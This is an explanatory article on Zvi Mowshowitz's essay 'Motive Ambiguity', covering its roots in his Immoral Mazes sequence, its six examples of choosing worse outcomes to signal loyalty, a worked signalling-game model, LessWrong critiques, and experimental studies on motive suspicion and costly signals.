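# "Motive Ambiguity": Zvi Mowshowitz's essay on choosing worse outcomes to prove loyalty

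## What does the essay say, and where did it come from?

*Motive Ambiguity* (2020), a short essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people sometimes deliberately choose a worse option over a better one to make their motives clear to an audience. When someone makes a good choice, an observer cannot tell whether they made it because it was good or for some other reason. A pointlessly bad choice leaves less doubt. Mowshowitz gives the example of a politician who can affirm a loyalty with a message backing either a beneficial policy or a useless and wasteful one. The politician backs the wasteful policy, because if they backed the beneficial one, observers could think, "Maybe they wanted people to benefit!"

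"Motive ambiguity" is Mowshowitz's name for the doubt an observer has whenever an act could have come from more than one motive. Deliberately choosing a worse outcome is a way to remove that doubt.

Mowshowitz is an American writer. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the podcast host Will Jarvis, in *Simulacra Levels, Moral Mazes, and COVID-19 with Zvi Mowshowitz*, introduced him as a former professional trader, the former chief executive of the medical start-up MetaMed and a member of the Hall of Fame of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason and decide better and who gather on the forum LessWrong. He now writes mainly about artificial intelligence, but in 2020 his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, covered games, economics, philosophy and trading. He wrote the essay for the blog and cross-posted it to LessWrong,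 where it is dated 15 December 2020. It takes about five minutes to read, and it later appeared in a book of the forum's best posts.

### The mazes behind the essay

Mowshowitz opens by calling the idea a central theme of an earlier and much longer work, and adds that it generalises. That work is *Immoral Mazes*, a "sequence" (LessWrong's term for a series of linked posts) in which he asks why life inside large organisations can become so bad for the people who manage them. LessWrong's *Moral Mazes* topic page dates the posts from late December 2019 to early February 2020. He took the maze idea from Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes*, a 1988 book about middle managers in American corporations. Mowshowitz uses "immoral maze" to mean an organisation with many layers of management, where internal politics decides careers and outcomes hardly matter.

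His argument starts with many managers competing for few promotions. Past a certain rank, everyone assumes that everyone else can do the job, so skill at running a factory no longer sets a candidate apart. Candidates compete instead on how completely they have given themselves over to getting ahead. Leaving would also mean losing much of what a manager has built up, since connections, local knowledge and status are worth little outside the firm. Mowshowitz calls the result "super-perfect competition". In the textbook model of perfect competition, participants break even because those who would lose can leave. When leaving itself brings a loss, they put in everything they have and still end up worse off.

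The essay develops the next step of the argument, which is about allies. A manager needs allies to rise, and wants allies who will rise too. Someone with a strong attachment to family, religion, a hobby or a moral principle may be distracted, and a distracted manager is a poor ally because they will probably lose. So ambitious managers avoid such people, and it hardly matters whether the distraction is real. In *Mazes Sequence Summary*, a digest he wrote a few months after the sequence, Mowshowitz writes that even appearing to care about anything other than the competition "costs you your allies". Managers who understand this learn to treat devotion to advancement as a virtue. They reward it in others and punish its absence, and once they have power they promote people like themselves.

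Mowshowitz told Jarvis that the more levels of hierarchy an organisation has, and the longer it lasts, the more toxic it becomes. On his account, mazes almost never get better, and a new chief executive with good intentions can seldom turn one round. He allowed for exceptions like Steve Jobs, but thought that boards mostly do not hire people with good intentions. He thinks improvement comes when the old organisation decays and a new one replaces it. In *Mazes Sequence Summary*, he complains that society increasingly prevents this by protecting large institutions from failure.

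When he finished the sequence, Mowshowitz said that something was missing from it. He had written as though self-interest explained how people behave in mazes, and he thought this was "far from the whole picture". He also believed there was a mindset that "instinctively and unselfishly opposes everything of value", but he could not find a way to describe it without sounding crazy. *Motive Ambiguity*, published ten months later, explains how a person with ordinary ambitions might come to behave as if they had that mindset, because the people who decide their future reward it, though the essay does not describe the mindset itself.

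### Six choices, told twice

Mowshowitz makes his case with six everyday choices and describes each one twice. In the first version, the person faces a trade-off, and people sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. He then changes the facts, in most cases so that the better option has no extra downside, and the person still chooses the worse one.

The factory example shows the change most clearly. A middle manager has to improve the production of widgets. At first he must choose between money and harm: he can neglect the plant, which will probably end up poisoning the water supply, or pay more for a policy that prevents the poisoning. In the second version, preventing it costs nothing extra, and he still chooses neglect. He does this for the superiors who will one day consider him for promotion. They want someone they can count on to make the quarterly numbers look good, without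 worrying about the long term or about who else might get hurt. If he protected the water, even for free, he might turn out to worry about such things, and so would not be "a reliable political ally".

In the trade-off version, the politician must choose between a bill that helps the general population and one that helps the biggest campaign contributor. In the retelling, nobody has to go without, because the beneficial message and the wasteful one affirm loyalty equally well on their face. Picking the wasteful message proves that the politician puts being seen as loyal above being useful. Mowshowitz doesn't say who is watching, but the contributor from the trade-off version is the natural candidate.

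Mowshowitz describes a start-up founder who can either build a sound product, one without technical debt (software shortcuts that somebody will have to repair later), or chase a "hockey stick" graph, the steeply rising growth curve that investors like to see. In the retelling, the founder could have both, because a sound product and a shoddy lookalike are equally likely to produce the graph and take about the same effort, time and money. The founder builds the shoddy one to show venture capitalists their devotion to the graph. The investors' profit depends on whoever decides the company's fate next, so they want a founder who thinks about what that person will look for. They see an interest in product quality as a distraction.

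Suppose you are taking your spouse out to dinner and can choose a restaurant you both love or one that only your spouse loves. If you pick the one you don't love, your spouse can be sure that you did not come for the food. As Mowshowitz explains it, you care more about your spouse's view of how much you care than about your own experience of the evening.

The gift example fits the pattern more loosely. In the initial trade-off, a handmade present is cheaper and more thoughtful but takes more time and is lower in quality, while one from a shop is better and quicker to get but costs more and feels generic. In the retelling, a rich giver makes the present by hand because buying one would be meaningless, and a poor giver buys one because a handmade present would not show that they care. Mowshowitz does not explain these choices. The most likely reading is that each gives up what is harder to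 spare, time for the rich giver and money for the poor one, to convince the recipient that they care.

The last example is a choice between a cheap scarf and a better, more expensive one when you are cold. Mowshowitz retells it as an old joke about two Russian oligarchs. One boasts that he paid ten thousand rubles for his scarf, and the other says that he bought the same scarf for twenty thousand. The second man's boast works because the extra ten thousand bought no extra warmth. It shows the first man that he can afford to waste money and cares a great deal about showing it. If anyone thought he had bought the scarf for ordinary usefulness, the boast would fail.

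Mowshowitz describes the worse choice in all these cases as a costly signal. In economics and biology, this term means an act that people find convincing because someone without the trait it advertises would lose too much by doing it. A long guarantee on a car is an example, since a firm that sold unreliable cars would lose a lot of money honouring it. In the essay, the trait is a person's top priority, and the loss is whatever the person ruins or gives up. "Worse" refers only to the physical consequences for the water, the food or the software, not to what observers infer from the choice.

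Mowshowitz argues that if you choose the better option, observers will suspect you chose it because it was better. He says choosing the worse one shows them how little you care about making the world better, and that you care more about having them notice and trust this indifference. In his summary, the person takes the worse action "because it is worse".

Mowshowitz notes that a person has a motive to destroy something only if others might plausibly think they favour it. If everybody already knows that the manager does not care about the river, he can safely leave it clean, since nobody will think he did so out of conscience.

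Mowshowitz expects the pull to be strongest among people who want others to see them as motivated on "level three". This is one of four simulacra levels, which LessWrong writers adapted from the sociologist Jean Baudrillard to sort statements by people's reasons for making them. LessWrong's reference page *Simulacrum Levels* explains them with the sentence "There's a lion across the river." A speaker at level one says this because there is a lion. At level two, the speaker wants people to stay on this side of the river, whether or not there is a lion. At level three, the sentence means that the speaker is with the popular kids, who are too cool to cross. At level four, it is a calculated position that has tested well with undecided voters. One can tell the levels apart by asking what would make the speaker say the opposite, which would be evidence at level one and a change in what the group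 says at level three.

Actions can work the same way as sentences. If a manager wants to be seen as a level-three person, neglecting the plant signals that he belongs, while protecting the water would suggest that he still pays attention to it. Mowshowitz adds that the effect may matter for motives at every level.

### The wider claims

Mowshowitz then extends the argument from offices and restaurants to time, pain and every preference a person has. He concludes that anything that wants your loyalty will do its best to have you "sacrifice and destroy everything you hold dear". The sacrifice must be something you value, because giving up something you never wanted would not prove your loyalty.

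Mowshowitz also gives a milder example involving money. He says one highly effective way to get people to spend is to make them choose between paying and admitting, a little awkwardly, that they would rather not. This explains the advice never to ask what the wine costs, since asking would ruin the evening.

Mowshowitz then criticizes his own September 2017 post, "Out to Get You". It had warned about things that seek your resources at your expense, through hidden fees, unwanted extras or products deliberately made worse so that you will pay for relief. Its targets included free mobile games and Facebook. He advised readers to walk away, to give in knowingly if the loss was limited and the deal worth it, to set a rule that capped the loss, or to prepare for a fight. He called giving in "getting got", and the oligarchs in the scarf joke actively want to get got. The post also hinted at the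 later idea by remarking that part of sending a strong enough signal is showing that you have let the contest for status take over your life. By December 2020 he considered the whole warning "insufficiently cynical", because he thought the motive was often purely to make your life worse, not to get your resources.

He makes the same complaint about conflict theorists, who see politics more as a struggle between groups with opposed interests than as a disagreement about what works. They hope the fight is over whether to enrich the wealthy or help the people, but Mowshowitz says it is often over whether to destroy the wealthy or hurt the people.

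Mowshowitz thinks the worst part is that none of this requires what he calls a zero-sum mentality, the belief that one person's gain is always another's loss. It is enough that the manager's superiors want to know whom they can rely on, even if they don't believe clean water would harm them. Where people do think in zero-sum terms, analyzing signals is "overthinking", because they see others' losses as their own gains and so want others to lose as much as possible.

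Mowshowitz then returns to the essay's opening lines with a remark about pain. Earlier in 2020, the LessWrong writer alkjash had argued in "Pain is not the unit of effort" that many people wrongly measure how hard someone is trying by how much they suffer. As a child, alkjash studied mathematics under a mother who took tiredness as a sign of doing one's best and offered a snack or a break. When alkjash looked happy for long stretches, she concluded that there was effort to spare and added hours. Mowshowitz accepts the argument for anyone who is looking to succeed, and pairs it with an older LessWrong slogan that money is the unit of caring, but he observes that people are not always looking to succeed. Pain may be a poor measure of effort and still be "the unit of scoring" if the people keeping score count what you have lost.

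Mowshowitz ends by saying that the world would be better if people treated more situations as ordinary trade-offs and fewer as occasions to prove something by choosing a worse outcome. He asks how to bring that about but doesn't offer an answer.

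## When would choosing the worse option pay?

Mowshowitz tells his examples as stories, without numbers, and a reader could easily doubt that a manager would poison a river only to win a promotion. Modelling the case as a signalling game helps, because the manager and his boss must then each make a sensible choice given what the other is doing. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the essay.

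### The factory in numbers

Suppose half of a company's middle managers care about the river and half are indifferent to it. The boss can't tell them apart, and he promotes a manager only if he is at least 80% sure that the manager doesn't care. A promotion is worth 5 points to either kind of manager. Poisoning the river takes 10 points from a caring manager, mostly through guilt, and 1 point from an indifferent manager, through inconvenience. As in the essay, keeping the river clean costs nothing extra. Each poisoning takes 100 points from the town.

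If every manager keeps the river clean, the boss is only 50% sure that any given manager is indifferent, so he promotes nobody. If he instead promotes those who poison it, an indifferent manager who does so gains 5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 4. A caring manager would gain 5 but lose 10, so he leaves the river clean and isn't promoted. Since only indifferent managers poison the river, the boss can be certain about anyone who does, and he has good reason to keep this policy.

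| | Cost of poisoning | Net result if promotion is worth 5 | Net result if promotion is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent manager | 1 | +4 | +11 |
| Caring manager | 10 | −5 | +2 |

This works whenever the promotion is worth more than an indifferent manager loses by poisoning (1) and less than a caring one loses (10). If the promotion is worth 12, a caring manager who poisons gains 2, so both kinds would do it, and the boss is again only 50% sure that a manager who poisons is indifferent. He could still learn something by making the reward uncertain. If he promotes only five in six of the managers who poison, the reward is worth 10 on average and a caring manager just breaks even. The boss can then be at least 80% sure as long as no more than a quarter of the caring managers poison. To be certain, he has to demand a worse act when the promotion is worth more. For a promotion worth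 12, a caring manager would have to lose more than 12 by doing it.

If the promotion is again worth 5 and everyone knows that 90% of managers are indifferent, the boss is already surer than he needs to be, so he can promote without proof and the river stays clean. This matches Mowshowitz's remark that not poisoning is safe once everybody knows you don't care. But if the boss has got used to poisoned rivers, he will read a clean one as a sign that this manager belongs to the caring 10%. Indifferent managers will then go on poisoning, because a payoff of 4 is better than nothing, even though nobody would need the proof if they all stopped. A manager is safe leaving the river clean only if the boss is sure about him in particular, or doesn't hold a clean river against him.

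The economist Michael Spence worked out this kind of reasoning for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see ability directly, but a degree can be evidence of it even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying harder. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued similarly in 1975 that an animal's handicap, such as a huge tail, is convincing evidence of its strength because a weak animal could not cope with it.

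In the factory example, the manager bears 1 of the total damage of 101, and the town bears the other 100. The town's loss doesn't affect whether the signal works, which depends only on how much more one kind of manager loses from the act than the other. Burning his own money wouldn't work if both kinds mind losing it equally, because both would burn 3 for a job worth 5 and the boss would learn nothing. Talk is also too weak, since a caring manager who finds it mildly unpleasant to mock environmentalists over dinner will still do it for a promotion. The boss needs an act that is painful to people who care and nearly painless to everyone else, and damaging the thing they care about is an obvious candidate.

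The result can be very wasteful. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note on Spence's paper, Autor points out that a free market can produce too much information, because what people learn may be worth less to society than it costs to reveal. Here the poisoning would be worthwhile only if the boss's certainty were worth more than 96 to somebody.

### Why would the boss mind?

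Mowshowitz insists that none of this assumes a zero-sum mentality. In the comments, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asked why the boss would then want to make sure that a manager doesn't care about the environment. The one answer she could think of was that the boss might expect the manager's outside concerns to interfere with the company's interests later. But this seemed to her to bring back zero-sum situations, or at least trade-offs.

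Her answer is right, and it explains where the 80% comes from. Suppose the boss gains 1 by promoting an indifferent ally and loses 4 by promoting a caring one, who will some day refuse to save money at the river's expense. When he is 80% confident that a manager is indifferent, his expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals his expected loss (0.2 × 4), so he needs at least that much confidence to promote. If such conflicts were rarer and he lost only 1 by promoting a caring ally, he would promote at 50% and would need no proof from anyone in this company. If river and profit never conflicted, he would lose nothing by promoting a caring manager.

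So Mowshowitz is right that nobody has to regard the town's loss as a gain, and that the choice itself can involve no trade-off. But the boss does have to expect trade-offs later. That belief is far more ordinary than a zero-sum mentality, and Mowshowitz's earlier account of ambitious managers who avoid distracted allies includes it. The essay would be clearer if he had repeated it.

Salamon also noticed that the same concern for reputation can protect the river. A manager might keep it clean so that others think he cares about good things, which is an attractive trait in a spouse, a friend and some kinds of employee. In the game, however, a clean river would be weak evidence that he cares, because an indifferent manager will also keep it clean when doing so is free. A caring manager would have to do something an indifferent one would not, such as paying for a better filter out of his own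 bonus. Whether signalling leads people to do harm or good therefore depends largely on what the receiver is looking for.

### Can the receiver read the signal?

An assumption of the game is that the boss sees the poisoning and understands why it happened. Several of the essay's critics doubted this for one or another of its examples.

The start-up example is the least convincing. It was the one that philh, who reviewed the essay a year later for LessWrong's annual vote on its best posts, did not believe, and the one closest to philh's own expertise. A founder gains by writing bad software only if investors know it is bad and care more about what it suggests about the founder's loyalty than about what it suggests about the founder's ability. Investors who hear about the bad code could just as easily conclude that the growth won't last.

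Mowshowitz has a partial reply, since in his version the bad code doesn't hurt the growth curve the investors want. But they still have to see the code. If they can't, a founder's claim that he cut every corner proves nothing, because a founder with excellent software could say the same without sacrificing anything.

ChristianKl, another commenter, objected to the politician example, arguing that politicians show loyalty to lobbyists by doing exactly what the lobbyists ask. On this view, a politician who is handed an amendment shows loyalty by pushing it through unchanged without asking about its effects, not by adding words to make it more wasteful. People need symbolic gestures only when they can't provide something of value directly. ChristianKl asked for a case from Western politics in which the suspicion that a politician wanted people to benefit would matter, and nobody in the thread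 supplied one.

The best reply is that obedience is only informative when someone does what they otherwise wouldn't. If a lobbyist asks only for good laws, a public-spirited politician and a bought one will both vote for them. A commenter called newcom recalled the interrogator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* explaining that a man's obedience is not enough, because unless he is suffering you can't know whether he is following your will or his own. A lobbyist who wants to test a politician might therefore ask for something harmful. But most lobbyists have real favours to ask, and a harmful bill that makes the client money tests loyalty just as well as one that benefits nobody. If ChristianKl's objection is right, asking for a useless policy could make sense mainly when the politician has no real favour to give yet, for instance before winning office.

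ChristianKl also offered a milder reading, using the example of the European Medicines Agency, which approved a COVID-19 vaccine later than other regulators. ChristianKl saw the delay as a display of loyalty to the ideal of safety that wasn't meant to suggest the agency didn't want to help people. The same reading fits the factory example, since the boss needs a manager who ranks the river below the quarterly numbers, not one who hates it.

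A poisoned river may also just look like bad management. In another of the later reviews, DirectedEvolution raised this problem for "disambiguating destruction", meaning pointless harm done only to make a motive clear. The manager may have poisoned the water because he doesn't know how to run a factory. The spouse who picks the restaurant he dislikes may be insecure, or may want a favour in return later.

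How much this matters depends on how common incompetence is. Suppose the company also has bunglers, who poison rivers by accident and whom the boss doesn't want to promote either, and the other managers are split evenly between caring and indifferent. If 20% of managers are bunglers, then 40% poison on purpose and 20% by mistake, so the boss can be only 67% sure that a manager who poisons a river is indifferent. Poisoning stops working as a signal once more than one manager in nine is a bungler.

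DirectedEvolution suggested getting round this with a cover story that everyone involved knows to be false. Outsiders hear a reasonable explanation for the harm, while insiders recognise a show of loyalty. A manager who can fluently explain in budget terms why the plant needed less maintenance also shows that the harm was deliberate. But the town and the regulator have to believe the story, and the boss has to see through it. If the risk of prosecution lowers an indifferent manager's payoff from polluting by more than 4, he will leave the river clean and go without the promotion.

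### Proofs that people welcome

philh sorted the examples by who pays. With the scarf, the gift and (mostly) the restaurant, the cost falls on the sender, and philh saw nothing new in them. The scarf is what economists call a Veblen good, a luxury that people want because it is expensive. The manager and the politician are different because other people pay. philh came to suspect that these cases had seemed so worrying at first only because they stood next to the ordinary, believable ones, and moved from liking the essay to a slightly negative view of it.

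A commenter with the username Unnamed distinguished the cases differently, by what each person demonstrates. The manager, the politician and the founder all destroy something valuable to demonstrate what most LessWrong readers would consider a vice, whereas taking your spouse to a restaurant that only they love demonstrates devotion. Unnamed also doubted that this restaurant is the worse choice. Couples do things they both like all the time, so a spouse may rarely get to do the things that only they like, and going there shows both of them that the evening is special.

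Both distinctions are sound, but neither shows that the mechanism is different. The husband at the restaurant and the manager at the factory each do something that would not be worthwhile for someone without the trait. The cases differ in whether the trait is good and who is made worse off by proving it, and those differences determine whether anyone should object.

Salamon approached the same problem by looking for deliberate sacrifices that she was glad people made. Children spend the night in the scarier part of a wood because it is scarier. A boy gathers rare flowers for a girl so that she will know how long it took. Jugglers practise with slippery balls that are harder to juggle and no prettier to watch. Someone giving up chocolate buys an expensive box, smells it and throws it away, to make refusing easier next time. Her last example was a true story about a friend she called Alex,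 who was used to losing conflicts after years of bullying at school. At 18, Alex spent an afternoon baking cookies for a house of twelve hungry people, then refused for hours to let anyone eat them. The housemates were furious, but Alex remained glad to have done it.

Yoav Ravid replied that most of these examples are about challenge and effort, and that a risky campsite or a rare flower isn't strictly worse. Salamon then changed the flower example so that the rare flower is a little uglier and smells less nice, and the girl doesn't like it much. She may still be delighted that he went to so much trouble.

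Salamon wanted a formal way to separate her examples from Mowshowitz's, and the factory game provides a rough one, which is to count the sender's losses separately from everyone else's. The campers, the boy, the jugglers and the chocolate-lover bear nearly all of the losses themselves. Alex's housemates did not agree to theirs, which makes this example the closest of the five to the factory, though they lost only a few hours of cookies and the main audience was Alex.

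Rudi C disliked all five anyway, because they waste something to get a result that honesty or self-control could have achieved. Jugglers who want a challenge could juggle more balls, which would at least be more fun to watch. A good test for any costly signal, including those whose senders bear the whole loss, is whether another act would be just as convincing and waste less.

### Cheaper ways to settle the doubt

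*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) offers an explanation that may apply to not asking what the wine costs, and it is kinder than Mowshowitz's. The paper starts from the observation that we are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has.

In their "envelope game", one player receives a sealed envelope each round showing how much she would gain by cheating. She chooses whether to open it, and then whether to cooperate or cheat. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue. Suppose, for example, that a lasting relationship is worth 10 to her, and that the gain from cheating is usually 2 but is 20 one time in five. If she looks, she will cheat whenever she finds 20. But the average gain from cheating is only 5.6, so if her partner leaves anyone who looks, she does best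 to keep the envelope shut and cooperate every time. Her partner has reason to insist on this because, in the model, an occasional betrayal does more harm than the usual cooperation does good.

Not looking settles the doubt about her motives without anyone having to wreck anything, but it works only if her partner can tell whether she looked. It can also serve harmful ends. A manager who never asks what the plant discharges into the river shows his boss that the answer would make no difference to him, without having to deliberately choose to poison the river.

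Groups can also deal with doubtful motives by refusing to listen to excuses. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) ask why people who can weigh circumstances so often live by rules that ignore them. Suppose two flatmates each clean when they think it is their turn. If one says they were too overworked to clean, the other can't tell whether it is true. If they follow a fixed rota instead, missing a day breaks the rule whatever the reason.

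In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project and then meet partners who decide whether to trust them. People differ in patience, on a scale from 0 to 1, and patient people are more trustworthy because they value their future reputation more. Contributing normally lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and gives others 0.75. One time in five, hardship raises the contributor's loss to 2, which makes contributing wasteful. Under a flexible norm, partners trust anyone who seems to have had a good excuse, while under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

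Suppose a person who shirks in normal times has a 40% chance of passing for someone in hardship. Using the paper's figures for the burden of contributing, contributing in normal times is worthwhile for people with patience above about 0.42 under the flexible norm, and above 0.25 under the rigid one. People between those thresholds are opportunists who contribute only when excuses don't work. But under the rigid norm, people with patience above 0.67 contribute even in real hardship, giving up 2 to provide others with 0.75. Where both norms can survive, Lie-Panis and colleagues calculate in their supplement that rigidity wastes between 33% and 71% of the project's maximum yield. Only the flexible norm survives when people are patient and excuses are hard to fake. As patience falls and excuses become easier to fake, only the rigid norm survives, and eventually trust fails altogether.

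The benefit to others doesn't affect whether the conditions for either norm are met, just as the town's loss in the factory game doesn't affect whether the manager's signal works. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore also consider contributions that help nobody, such as loyalty tests and initiation rites. In that case, people behave exactly as before, but rigidity wastes more.

The parallel has limits. The model's loyalty tests are useless but not harmful. The same algebra would allow for harm to outsiders, but Lie-Panis and colleagues don't consider that case. Everyone in their model faces the same losses, and patient people accept them because they value future trust more, whereas the factory example depends on caring managers finding the act more painful. The doubt is also reversed, because their observers wonder whether someone who failed to help had a good excuse, while Mowshowitz's boss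 sees a clean river and wonders whether there was a good motive.

The paper is theoretical and contains no new data. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict flexible rules among family and close friends, and rigid ones among strangers and coworkers, who have less of a future relationship to protect. If the same holds for proofs of loyalty, we should expect bosses to demand them more often than spouses do.

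## How often do people really do this?

Mowshowitz offers no data, and DirectedEvolution concluded in the LessWrong review that deliberate harm to prove loyalty is probably rare. People dislike being pressured to do pointless harm, so a management team, a company or a whole industry can adopt written or unwritten rules against it. An army that makes soldiers prove their loyalty through misery may also find it harder to recruit.

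DirectedEvolution also argued that harm usually has a more ordinary explanation than a wish to prove loyalty. A manager whose plant pollutes a river may have been saving money, made a mistake, or taken a risk that turned out badly. He may care less about rivers than his critics do. He may even have made a mistake and later claimed he did it out of loyalty. And because almost everyone is loyal to somebody, a destructive act could often have impressed a boss or a spouse, whether or not anyone meant it to.

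Suppose, for illustration, that one harmful decision in a hundred is a deliberate display of loyalty, and that the boss later promotes the manager in 90% of those cases and 30% of the others. If a manager neglects a plant and is then promoted, the chance that the neglect was a deliberate display is still only about 3%.

The case for rarity is stronger for some of the essay's examples than for others. DirectedEvolution's girlfriend said she wouldn't want to go to a restaurant only she loved, because part of her enjoyment is her partner's enjoyment. Couples who feel this way have little reason to want the sacrifice. But a boss may not care about the town downstream, and managers can agree to spare one another without sparing the town, which isn't a party to the agreement. DirectedEvolution partly allowed for this by expecting the behaviour to last only where empathy is low and people can't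 enforce a social contract.

If managers have convincing cover stories, though, outsiders will find few clear cases even if the behaviour is common. DirectedEvolution compared this to sex in a stereotypically Victorian society, where everyone hides it and anyone who had never heard of it would find the idea absurd. But even there people would eventually work it out, and DirectedEvolution thought that if pointless harm were common, readers should be able to find examples in their own lives. DirectedEvolution couldn't, and neither could several commenters. An uncle who had spent his career in the wine industry recalled his company refusing to do business in corrupt countries even when it could have profited.

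As DirectedEvolution admitted, these are anecdotes, and LessWrong commenters and one man from the wine trade don't represent ambitious middle managers well. But those who believe people do this can't keep treating the lack of evidence as a sign that it is well hidden. DirectedEvolution asked for scientific studies, and researchers have tested several of the essay's assumptions separately, though mostly to answer other questions.

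### Suspicion of good deeds

In Mowshowitz's example, a boss marks a manager down for keeping a river clean because the manager may have had a good motive. Psychologists have mostly studied the opposite suspicion, that someone who did good had a selfish motive. In both cases, observers care so much about motive that they can think less of someone for producing a better result.

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked 162 adults about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace for several hours a week to win her affection. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Participants rated him less moral when he volunteered at the shelter (4.75 on a nine-point scale) than at the coffee shop (5.62), even though he had the same motive and did a good job in both places.

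In another experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a promoter for a fund-raising drive. One promoter kept 5% of what he raised, while the other charged a flat $10,000 but usually raised less. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average before they would hire the promoter who took a percentage. Those who imagined running a corporation gave up about $59,000. The choices were hypothetical, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. But the participants were in the boss's position, and they accepted a worse result for their own cause to avoid someone whose motives they disliked.

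Newman and Cain based the promoter on Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, people criticized him fiercely and the company soon collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual fund-raiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

This suspicion can be removed easily by prompting people to compare the alternatives. A third group in the volunteering experiment read about both men and rated them about equally moral. In a further experiment with 145 people, participants rated a business owner who gave millions to charity to attract customers lower than one who spent the money on advertising. When the researchers reminded people that the donor could have bought advertising instead, and that the advertiser could have donated, they rated the donor higher. So people who judge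 one act at a time may penalise a good deed that they would prefer in a direct comparison. A boss choosing which of two candidates to promote does compare them directly, although he may be looking for a trait other than morality.

In *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (2026), Hafenbrädl argues that people withhold praise and trust from those who try to get them without making a sacrifice. He repeated the shelter experiment with 798 Americans and got a similar result, with scores of 4.63 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop. In a new version, the man admits to the woman beforehand that he is volunteering only because he wants to date her. The scores were then 5.07 and 5.09, so the penalty for helping the homeless disappeared.

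Keeping quiet about a good deed also helped. Hafenbrädl told 601 people about a resort owner who cares only about money. The owner scored 6.53 when he cleaned a littered beach and advertised the cleanup, 6.98 when he cleaned it and hardly anyone knew, and 7.15 when he refurbished his kitchen and pool instead. The last two scores did not differ significantly.

In these experiments, someone under suspicion can keep the good result, such as a clean beach, and give up only the credit for it. This wouldn't help Mowshowitz's manager, because a confession is believable when the speaker loses something by making it, and the manager would gain a promotion.

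### Credit for useless effort

A second assumption is that observers give people credit for a sacrifice that achieves nothing. Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (*The Moralization of Effort*, 2023) ran eight studies on work, fitness and charitable fund-raising, with 5,502 participants, and found that people take displays of effort as a sign of good character.

One of the studies describes two workers in a widget factory, Justin and Mark, who each make about six widgets an hour, 96% of which work. Both go as fast as they can, but Justin finds the work easy and Mark finds it hard. Nobody gains from Mark's extra effort, yet participants rated him higher on traits such as honesty and dedication.

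Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle*, repeated this study in Germany and Mexico in 2024, with 682 people in the final sample. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Mark 5.23 and Justin 4.95 for traits such as honesty. The effect appeared again but was mostly smaller than in the original. Every participant read about both men, so the effect survived a direct comparison, unlike the suspicion of the volunteer. Tissot and Roth excluded anyone who did not rate Mark as the harder worker, so their figures describe only people who had noticed his effort.

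Mark's struggle made him seem less competent than Justin (5.23 against 6.12), a gap about three times as large as his lead on honesty. German participants thought the two men deserved about the same pay, and Mexican participants gave slightly more to Justin. These results support DirectedEvolution's worry that a display of sacrifice can look like incompetence. A boss who already assumes that every candidate can do the job, as Mowshowitz says bosses in mazes do, might not mind. Celniker and colleagues had found that people were more likely to choose the harder worker as a cooperation partner, but Tissot and Roth did not test this.

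Effort impresses people only up to a point. Tissot and Roth describe experiments by Berry and Lucas in which admiration levelled off once someone did more than society expects, for example by returning three days in a row to the spot where they had found a wallet. If sacrifices generally work this way, someone who wants to stand out gains little by wasting more and more time.

Mark's effort was useless, but it did no damage. Johnson and Park (2019), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, found something closer to people rewarding the worse option. Their participants thought better of donors who gave time than of donors who gave money, even when both gave up comparable resources. The participants correctly believed that donating time is typically less effective, but they saw it as a sign of greater emotional investment in the cause.

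This resembles the rich man's handmade present in Mowshowitz's essay. It shows that observers can prefer a donor whose help achieves less. But the observers weren't rewarding the donor for achieving less, and presumably they would have liked a donation of time even more if it had worked well.

Sosis and Bressler (2003) provide historical evidence on useless sacrifice in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*. They collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 American communes imposed on their members in the nineteenth century. A commune can't survive unless its members do their share of the work, so if burdensome rules keep out or reform the half-hearted, strict communes should last longer. They tested this, along with the idea that burdensome rules and religion reinforce each other, and found support for parts of the theory.

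These were real groups whose members gave up real comforts to belong. But communes that last have more time to accumulate rules, and members who are already committed may accept stricter ones. Religion also complicates the comparison. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that members of religious communes expect their main reward in the afterlife, so a disappointing life in the commune gives them less reason to leave. And the burden of the rules fell on the members themselves, so the records don't show whether people would harm outsiders to win a group's trust.

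### Doing worse on purpose

The best experimental evidence that people will choose a worse result for the sake of appearances is in *Lying to appear honest* (Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso, 2020). The researchers suspected that people sometimes lie because the truth is too good to be believed. In one experiment, participants played a game of chance in private and were paid for each win they reported. Some of those who won very often reported fewer wins than they had, and so gave up money.

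Inverse's *Counterintuitive study reveals a potential silver lining to lying* gives the numbers for a student version of the experiment. Among players with ordinary random results, 3 (4%) under-reported their wins. Among players whom the game had secretly given a perfect score, 18 did, almost one in four. These players deserved the full bonus but couldn't prove it, and to claim it they had to tell a researcher in person that they had won every time.

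SciTechDaily describes another of the experiments, in which 115 Israeli lawyers imagined telling a client to expect a bill for between 60 and 90 hours. The client could not check how long the work took. Of the lawyers told that they had worked 90 hours, 18% billed for fewer, and of those told that they had worked 60, 17% billed for more. So the lawyers were about as willing to lie at their own expense to look honest as they were to lie for gain.

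This is very close to Mowshowitz's reasoning. The players had a better and a worse option, choosing the better one could make them look bad, and some chose the worse one to avoid that. But about three in four of the perfect scorers still chose the better one. The liars also didn't destroy anything, since whatever they gave up stayed with the researchers or, in the lawyers' case, with the client. Someone willing to lose a small bonus of their own might still refuse to harm others by poisoning a river.

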